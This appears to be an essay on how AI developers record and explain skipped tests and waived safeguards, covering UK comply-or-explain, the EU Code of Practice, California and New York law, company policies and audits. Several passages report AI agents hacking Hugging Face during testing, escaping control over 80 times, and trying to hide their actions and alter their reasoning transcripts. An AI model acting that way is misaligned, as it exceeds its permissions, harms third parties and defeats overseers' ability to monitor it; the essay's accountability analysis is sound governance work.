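Companies required to give reasons may still give worthless ones. Britain provides good evidence of this, because its large companies have worked under a "comply or explain" system for decades. A company can depart from a provision of the corporate governance code, such as how many directors must be independent, if it explains why in its annual report.

Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. They checked each available annual report against eight provisions of the governance code and found 1,576 departures. In 17% of these, the company gave no explanation, although the code required one. For most provisions, only about a fifth of departures had a specific explanation, meaning one that contained checkable facts about the company's circumstances.

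In 2002, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline explained that it gave executives contracts with two years' notice to stop them from taking valuable knowledge to competitors when they left, and it described the contract terms that served this purpose. The services company Rentokil Initial gave a more general reason in 1998, writing that its long contracts were "in the best interests of the company". An AI developer could be just as general by writing that it "judged the remaining risk acceptable", which would fit any release.

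Companies tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they complied. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that shareholders seemed indifferent to the quality of explanations, even though it was related to non-complying companies' share performance. A later version of the study, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), again reported frequent standard explanations and discussed problems with monitoring and enforcement.

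Specific explanations became more common after 2001, perhaps because the collapse of two large American companies, Enron and WorldCom, drew attention to governance. But companies were also complying more often, so the increase may partly reflect which departures were left to explain.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the UK Corporate Governance Code, reported in its 2021 guidance, *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, that companies still preferred "tick-box compliance" to high-quality reporting. The 2026 edition added that several companies had claimed full compliance although they had clearly departed from at least one provision.

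The FRC wants an explanation to give the background, a convincing reason, the risks and how the company is reducing them, and a timescale, all in plain language. These criteria overlap with most of the fields in a decision log, but they do not require a company to name who made the decision or report dissent. The FRC also thinks that a good explanation is better evidence of sound governance than complying with every provision, and urges investors not to favour strict compliance for its own sake.

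AI developers would face similar pressure. If journalists counted log entries and treated each as an admission of fault, the company with the fewest entries would look safest, and staff would learn to record less. Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect. Readers should judge entries by their content rather than their number, and auditors should look especially closely at a major release with no entries.

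Better forms can prevent some box-ticking. The software that stores the log could reject an entry with no test result attached, or a renewal that repeats the old reason without new evidence. An outside reviewer could also grade a random sample of entries as Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did, sorting explanations into none, general and specific. The grades would be easy to publish without revealing sensitive details. But a specific explanation can still be wrong, as the researchers found in some cases, so the reviewer would also need to check a few against the test results.

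Some requirements may not suit this system. In the British study, more than 95% of companies met the minimum numbers of non-executive and independent directors by 2004, but the few that did not were the most likely to give no explanation. The researchers suggested that regulators could have made these minimums compulsory. AI companies or regulators could likewise prohibit waivers of certain mitigations, such as basic security for the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons.

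## What laws, standards and company policies already require

AI developers must already record some of what they left out and why. The EU has the strictest rules, while American state laws mostly cover what a developer did. The rules differ in which decisions not to act they cover, how soon staff must record them, and who can read the records.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

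A signatory must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The framework has to set measurable risk tiers, outline the mitigations for each tier, and set out when during development staff will run lighter tests. It therefore works as a partial plan, and staff cannot quietly rewrite it because every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. But a signatory only has to describe its methods in general terms, so it could probably replace one biology test with an easier one without departing from the framework.

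Signatories to the Code must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and sooner if they have reason to think their compliance has slipped. The assessment must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence", which includes any evaluation or mitigation that the framework called for and staff left out. The main weakness is that staff can write the explanation up to a year after the decision, when they already know whether anything went wrong. It is also unclear who will read the assessment. Signatories must send the AI Office their framework and every update, but the Code does not require them to send the assessment, so the office may have to ask for it.

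#### Reasons for a release

The record of the release decision has a much tighter deadline. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

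Signatories should give the AI Office the report by release day, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still immediately send its reasons for proceeding.

These rules cover releases on ambiguous results fairly well. A signatory can go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin in case tests may have understated what the model can do. The second item on the list is close to the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three reports they scored. For GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have used this item to state what evidence of long-range autonomy would change its mind. However, a signatory does not have to name who made the decision or mention anyone who disagreed.

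#### Tests that a signatory leaves out

Skipped tests are harder to find in a Model Report because they have no results to report. Signatories must include all evaluation results that are "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The Code has a good rule for one kind of omission. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, and one that does not must justify this in the Model Report. The Code accepts only two reasons. The first is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is that the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must also account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Meeting a launch date is not an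 acceptable reason. The same approach would suit other skipped tests, because the developer has to pick a reason from a short list, support it, and draw a less confident conclusion.

The "similarly safe or safer" route deserves more scrutiny, because it also excuses a signatory from publishing a summary of the Model Report and from updating the report every six months. To use it, the signatory compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and must show three things:

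- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

The signatory must justify this comparison in the Model Report, so the AI Office can check it. If the reference model later stops qualifying as safe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but the choice of reference model is a weak point. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment, as long as the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

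Google's February 2026 upgrade of Deep Think would have had trouble qualifying, since it scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning. The Code also requires signatories to update their Model Report before releasing a deliberate change that materially improves a model's abilities, and it lists using more computing power when answering as an example. The AI Office may therefore have an explanation of the upgrade that the public has not seen.

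#### Waivers and "key decisions"

For security, the Code works like Britain's "comply or explain" system, but is stricter. It lists specific measures, such as background checks on staff with access to a model's unreleased weights. A signatory can replace a listed measure only with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and it must justify the alternative in the Model Report. For safeguards against misuse, such as filters and monitoring, the Code gives examples and lets each signatory decide what is appropriate, so a company may never need a waiver, as with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard.

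Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and mitigations for at least ten years after release. The provision closest to requiring a decision log is looser. It requires them to "keep track of" the key decisions in their risk management, but they need not store the records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. The record of a skipped test could therefore be a few chat messages that staff piece together two years later, after a regulator asks about it.

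The Code's preamble justifies keeping records before any serious incident because the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. This is also a good argument for recording why a company skipped a test, since those reasons can be lost in the same way.

Outsiders see much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results and mitigations at a high level but does not have to give the reasons for the release.

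### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and "other steps taken" to follow the framework.

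The list does not include steps not taken. A developer that skips a promised evaluation or waives a mitigation may break the law, but the law does not require it to record that it did so. If a result is ambiguous, the developer must summarise it but does not have to give its reasons for going ahead.

SB 53 is stronger on changes to a developer's framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though it could still release a model under the new version a few weeks before explaining the change. The framework must also describe how the developer decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. Outsiders can judge whether this method is reasonable, but they may never learn how the developer applied it to a particular update.

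The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that drops one evaluation and then writes in its system card that it ran them all could be breaking the law. The ban would make a published decision log more believable, but it gives developers no reason to start one. A cautious lawyer might even advise against it, since the easiest way to avoid making a false statement about a dropped evaluation is to write nothing about it.

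Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. They normally do this every three months, though they can set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law and cover only assessments that took place.

#### The test records that New York dropped

The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further, requiring developers to record their tests and results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She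 had already agreed with legislators to change it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the full text of the amendment, which repealed the original article and replaced it with one much closer to California's. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027 and omits the duty to keep test records.

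| Subject | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Developers keep replicable records for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years | No such duty |
| Misleading documents | Developers must not knowingly make false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" | Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for good faith. The text does not mention omissions |
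| Dangerous releases | Developers must not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Unredacted documents | Developers keep the full safety protocol, with dated revisions, for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years | Developers keep whatever they redacted for five years |

The law firm Morrison Foerster takes a milder view of the amendment in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describing the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". This is fair for published documents, but the test records were mainly valuable to investigators, who could have used them to check a system card or to find out which of several versions of a test a developer had run.

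The records would not have listed skipped tests, because the duty covered only tests that a developer used in an assessment. But the developer also had to describe its testing procedure in detail in its safety protocol, so anyone with access to both documents could have looked for planned tests that had no record. The removal of "omissions" matters for the same reason, although a statement can still be misleading if it leaves out an important fact.

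New York could restore some of this without a new law. The amendment creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. The office also has more control than its Californian counterpart over the summaries on internal use, because developers need the office's approval to send them less often than every three months.

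### Standards that cover omissions

Two voluntary standards deal with omissions more directly than either state law. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, under which organisations should document the risks they will not, or cannot, measure. This applies to risks rather than individual tests, so a developer that planned three biology tests and ran only the easiest would still have measured the risk and would have nothing to document. NIST also lets each organisation decide when to write the record and who can read it.

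ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, a company must write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. An outside auditor then checks the statement. The statement is useful evidence about a company's permanent arrangements but not about a single release. If a company lists monitoring as a control and then launches a model with a faulty monitor, the statement stays the same.

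Like Europe's railway rule, the AI Act requires companies to record a decision that a requirement does not apply, but it sets a clear deadline. Products built for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, normally count as high-risk and carry heavier duties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that thinks its product is an exception must document its assessment before putting the product on the market. It must also register the product in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

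In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement but keeping the written assessment. Without registration, authorities would have no list of the products whose assessments they might want to see.

| Rule | Decisions not to act that it covers | Deadline for the record | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: framework assessment | Skipped evaluations and waived mitigations, if the framework called for them | Up to a year later | The company, and probably the AI Office on request |
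| EU Code: Model Report | Releases on ambiguous results, missing outside evaluations, and replaced security measures | Release day, with a short extension for some parts | The AI Office |
| EU Code: key decisions | Potentially all three kinds | None for compiling them | The AI Office on request |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | None directly, although developers must justify changes to their frameworks | 30 days after a change | The public |
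| NIST framework | Risks that nobody will measure | None | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Excluded controls | Before certification | Auditors |
| AI Act: high-risk exception | Decisions that the high-risk rules do not apply | Before the product goes on the market | National authorities on request |

### What the companies promise

Company policies can go further than the law, and Anthropic's does in several ways. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must disclose noteworthy deviations, even temporary ones, from its mitigations. It must also revisit certain decisions made between reports to use powerful models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable given new information. Few rules require a company to reconsider its decisions in this way. But GovAI points out that the reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

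Staff comment on each draft Risk Report, which creates an internal record of any disagreement. Their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before those two approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, then receive the comments with the report. At least 200 employees see a fully unredacted version. The public version does not have to mention internal objections.

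If an outside reviewer examines a Risk Report, Anthropic asks for a published account of any disagreement with the report's main claims. But its policy requires an outside review in only two cases. The first is when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report has significant redactions. The second is when the Trust requests a review, which may be private.

Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The company promises to investigate each report and document its findings. It also promises to update the board every quarter, even on reports that proved unfounded. If a breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board but only "may" notify the public. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions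 were right.

The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", but the policy does not require a written record of them. OpenAI's and xAI's disputed releases both depended on this kind of judgement.

#### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

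Outsiders would learn of this waiver because OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly. But the provision applies only when a competitor is the reason for the waiver. It would not require an announcement if OpenAI launched a model with a faulty monitor to meet a deadline. The framework also commits the company to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but for internal use.

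OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and it covers SB 53 and the EU Code in a separate Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53. Keeping the documents separate is practical because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, but it also affects which omissions are unlawful. If a company promises a test only in its voluntary policy, it can argue that SB 53 never required the test. It would still have to be careful about what it told the public, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

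#### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft rely more on internal approval. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a critical level can be generally released only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google also allows steps to be skipped "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", which closely resembles the wording of the EU Code.

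Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, staff give senior executives or their delegates the test results and a written case for release, and the executives make the final decision. Employees can raise concerns anonymously. Both companies should therefore have internal records of why they released a risky model, but neither document commits them to publishing exceptions or dissent.

### Exceptions that companies have disclosed

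The self-review that Anthropic published in October 2024 listed four lapses. Staff had finished one round of tests late, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without updating the policy. In one area, they had also not designed the tests to establish a promised safety buffer, which was supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale.

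In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, clarified the wording about autonomy tests, and acknowledged that it could not yet predict the buffer with confidence. These may all have been good decisions, and Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. But readers need both the old and the new text to tell whether compliance improved because Anthropic changed its behaviour or because the rules became easier to meet.

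The record in the fourth case, the missing elicitation techniques, is closer to what a decision log would provide. Staff noted the gaps in an internal report on the model's capabilities, and the public learned of them from the later review.

That month Anthropic also stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve beforehand. This objection is reasonable against a fixed list for all future models but much weaker against a plan for one model, which staff could file shortly before testing.

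On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive its stronger protections. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the main danger from weapons-related abilities came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal the model. This reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic published it before the release. However, Anthropic did not state in the entry whether it could have met the old requirement by 22 May. It would have had to address this in a decision log with a field for commercial reasons.

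In February 2026 Anthropic said it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful aims and explain how it had reduced them. Five days after the release, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered similar topics. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, so it had chosen this precaution before it knew the new model's results.

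OpenAI's clearest disclosure is its admission in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring of internal use fell short. The admission was public on the day of release, but readers could not tell when OpenAI had first noticed the ambiguity in its framework, who had chosen the narrower reading, or whether anyone inside the company had objected.

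## Whether a record makes a developer answerable

An AI developer could pre-register every evaluation and log every omission without changing its conduct. Outsiders would know more about its decisions, but the developer is answerable only if someone can act on that knowledge. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

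By this definition, the Midas Project cannot hold AI companies to account by itself. It can ask questions and pass judgement, but Google and OpenAI don't have to answer, and the worst it can do is embarrass them. For a decision log to make a developer answerable, four things have to be true:

1. The log is complete and candid.
2. It reaches somebody who is able to judge it.
3. That person can impose consequences, or persuade someone else to.
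4. The prospect of those consequences changes what the developer decides.

If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In practice they are not independent. For example, heavier penalties should make a developer take its decisions more seriously, but they also give its staff a reason to record less.

### Employees who stopped taking notes

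In 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling about 2.6 million small cars. The ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM had left the problem unresolved for 11 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why.

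Some employees told his investigators that they had taken no notes at critical safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want them to. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had banned note-taking. GM may therefore lack these records only because employees guessed at what the lawyers wanted. Jennings (2016), in a law journal article about GM, includes the reluctance to take notes among the problems the company still had to fix.

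The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation that advised GM employees, when they did write, to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". A decision log in this style would be nearly worthless, because "the misuse monitor does not perform to design" could describe a monitor that missed 1% of attacks or one that missed half.

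Valukas's team eventually uncovered what happened despite the missing notes, but it took more than 350 interviews and a review of more than 41 million documents. Few omissions will be investigated that thoroughly, and witnesses may not remember why they made a decision years earlier.

AI companies have similar reasons to be careful about what they write. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models attacked Hugging Face. In November 2026 California sued the company over its hacking incidents. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of deliberately omitting or removing protections while it trains and experiments with its models. The state might well have found out about the missing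 safeguards anyway, but a cautious lawyer could conclude that it had turned OpenAI's honest statement into an allegation.

A decision log would contain many such statements, like the chief executive's waiver for the faulty monitor on the invented model Heron. If someone later used Heron to hack a hospital, the waiver would give the hospital's lawyers very strong evidence that the company knew the monitor was faulty.

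### When silence counts against directors

Delaware law, by contrast, lets shareholders sue a company's directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee serious risks. The Delaware Supreme Court case *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak. Three people died, according to Sidley's *Best Practices for Minute-Taking*.

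Inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants for years, and several of the company's own tests had come back positive. The law firm WSGR explains that a shareholder obtained the board's minutes by using the right to inspect company records. The minutes contained almost nothing about food safety except a mention of favorable feedback from an outside audit firm. According to another law firm, Skadden (2019), the court found "no board-level discussion" of the bad reports in the minutes and held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor such risks. The court allowed the shareholder's case to go ahead.

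The court ruled only that the allegations, if true, were enough for a case. It did not find the directors liable. But shareholders have often struggled to get oversight claims past this stage, so directors had good reason to take notice.

Strine (2024), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that good minutes limit how widely shareholders can search a company's other records. He advises that minutes cover the material factors in a decision and incorporate the key documents the board considered. Strine now works with a law firm that advises companies, so his advice is more useful here as evidence that even someone concerned with protecting directors thinks they should write down why they made a decision.

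Delaware strengthened this incentive in March 2025, when it narrowed what shareholders can inspect. They can usually get formal records, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received, but emails and other informal messages are now harder to get. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. A company with proper minutes therefore has a better chance of keeping its emails private.

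OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so these rules matter to them. But shareholders probably couldn't obtain a log that stayed with an engineering team. They would have a better chance if staff sent the important entries to the board, and directors would then find it harder to claim that nobody had told them.

Shareholders are imperfect at holding a developer to account for public safety, though. They sue over harm to the company, so an omission that endangers other people but makes the company money gives them little to sue over.

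GM's employees worried that candid writing could hurt them, and Blue Bell's directors found that a missing record could hurt them too. A useful rule for decision logs would make leaving something out riskier than recording it candidly. For example, if a planned test appeared in neither the system card nor the log, a regulator could presume that the result was bad unless the developer proved otherwise. Honest entries would also need some protection, such as a lower penalty for an omission that staff recorded the day it happened. This protection should stop short of immunity, because otherwise a company could avoid any penalty for a reckless launch by recording it accurately.

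### Who should be able to read the log

Publishing every entry at once would sometimes help attackers, as with Heron's monitor, and might reveal training methods or launch plans to rivals. But much of what companies would prefer to hide would only embarrass them. For example, Heron's filter blocked 12% of ordinary coding requests. Customers would like to know that, and attackers could do little with it.

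*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) agrees that publication alone can't justify trust in AI companies, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and require experts to interpret. It proposes independent audits in which outsiders get secure access to private information, including governance records and staff interviews. Especially sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only some auditors would see it, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

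Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The right-hand column below applies them to a decision log.

| Level | How the audit works | Could auditors do it now? | What they could conclude about a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them | Yes, this is the best current practice | The entries agree with the documents the company supplied |
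| 2 | Auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the whole company | It is a near-term goal for the leading companies | Interviews and internal records revealed no important omission |
| 3 and 4 | Auditors take still less for granted, and at level 4 can rule out materially significant deception | No | At level 4, no important entry is missing or deliberately false |

Nobody can currently provide the strongest assurance, so even a well-audited log might have gaps. Level 2 would still be a big improvement, because developers now usually negotiate outside assessors' access case by case and can influence what the assessors examine and whether they publish their findings.

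With Heron, the public could see on launch day which requirement the company had waived, the job title of the person who approved the waiver, and when it expired. The company could publish details of the faulty monitor once staff had repaired it. Auditors would immediately see the full entries, along with the computer records needed to check for missing entries. A regulator could read anything on request and would automatically hear about any entry the auditors disputed.

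The company shouldn't have the final say on redactions. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". An auditor could check each redaction in a log and ask who would be harmed by publishing the passage, and for how long.

Access is also of little use to people who lack the time or skill to judge what they read. Three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties in Europe rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results itself (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An earlier issue covers criticism that the Commission is enforcing the AI Act too slowly and with too few resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

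Some of the underlying evidence is hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that these tools were "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to hide what they had done and modify the transcripts of their own reasoning. An auditor could therefore confirm that staff had logged every decision they knew about and still miss what the models did.

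Auditors have conflicts of interest too, because the company they audit usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between jobs in auditing and industry. They also recommend a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarizes an AI Office workshop that discussed similar issues.

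### California takes OpenAI to court

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers, but it had to leave enforcement to the state.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said his department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws. He sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

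The lawsuit does not settle the Midas Project's complaints. The first page of the state's filing cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and there is no public sign that the state has fined OpenAI over either complaint. These older laws may suit the state better because the July attack came from models that were being tested, and SB 53 deals mostly with published frameworks and reports. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the claim that OpenAI made deceptive statements about safety.

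Bonta's case still depends heavily on records. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To prove this, the state would have to establish what staff knew and when, which is what a log would contain. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An investigator with legal powers can evidently learn things that a watchdog cannot. But the state also says that OpenAI refused to provide details of "the full universe of incidents". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this allegation. If OpenAI had been required to keep a single dated log, the state could have demanded it by name, and there would have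 been much less to argue about over which documents were relevant.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, Nolan and Forlini report. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticises the law for requiring no independent audits and creating no dedicated regulator, and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That conclusion is a little harsh, since companies must also follow the frameworks they publish. But the state has no auditor assigned to detect violations that a company does not disclose.

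### The European Commission asks questions

The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and, as a last resort, remove them from the market. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

It used them for the first time that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had both broken into other organisations' systems during tests, then drew particular attention. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office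 documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. Companies can answer these questions from records they compile afterwards. A regulator interested in decisions not to act would also ask which safeguards staff had considered and rejected before the incidents, and request the notes they made at the time.

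Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Commission's inquiry the first test of the rules. The inquiry may also face a legal obstacle. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside it because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that failing to assess risks during internal research could still be a breach. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have less power over safeguards that a company waives in its own laboratory. Its power over evaluations skipped before a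 public release should be less affected, because the company then puts the model on the market.

| Forum | Can it make the developer explain? | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs and journalists | No | Bad publicity, or a complaint to a regulator |
| Shareholders | They can inspect some formal records | A lawsuit against the directors |
| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Fines under SB 53, or court orders and penalties under other laws |
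| European Commission | Yes, by formal request | Fines, or removal from the market |

### Has any release decision changed?

There is no clear public example of a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of a record or a complaint about an omission. The closest case may be Google's Deep Think, whose safety results Google published soon after the Midas Project asked about them. But subscribers were already using the model, and Google may have planned to publish the results then anyway.

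OpenAI's conduct is less encouraging. If the Midas Project is right about the missing risk tiers, OpenAI broke SB 53 with three more releases after the group complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. The first complaint evidently did not lead staff to check each system card against the promises in the company's new framework, though it may have made the company more careful in other ways.

Actual incidents have had more effect. Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months in September, after another escape. A company has reasons to stop after its models attack someone, including fear of a repeat, whether or not anyone complains.

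The lack of examples doesn't prove that records have no influence. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the general point that accountability takes place mostly after the event, although people may act in anticipation of it. If an executive ran a missing test because she didn't want to sign a log entry for skipping it, the public would see a normal release with one more result in the system card. Because successful deterrence is nearly invisible, people can easily defend a weak system by claiming that it deters.

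A rough calculation with invented figures suggests when a penalty might matter. Suppose that fixing a monitor would delay a launch by two weeks and cost the company $50 million, and that the company has a 10% chance of being caught if it launches without the fix. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of only $100,000, so the state would have to prove about 500 separate violations to make delay cheaper. A fine at the European limit of $600 million would have an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the delay would cost, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. Lawsuits, lost customers and executives' consciences also matter. Still, if American sponsors could ignore fines for late trial results because nobody collected them, AI companies can presumably ignore uncollected fines too.

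Customers could respond faster than courts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. A ministry could penalize a developer before a release, instead of years later, by refusing to buy a model with an unexplained waiver, and it would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. This would work best if several large buyers did the same, because a developer could withstand losing one.

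### What insiders can add

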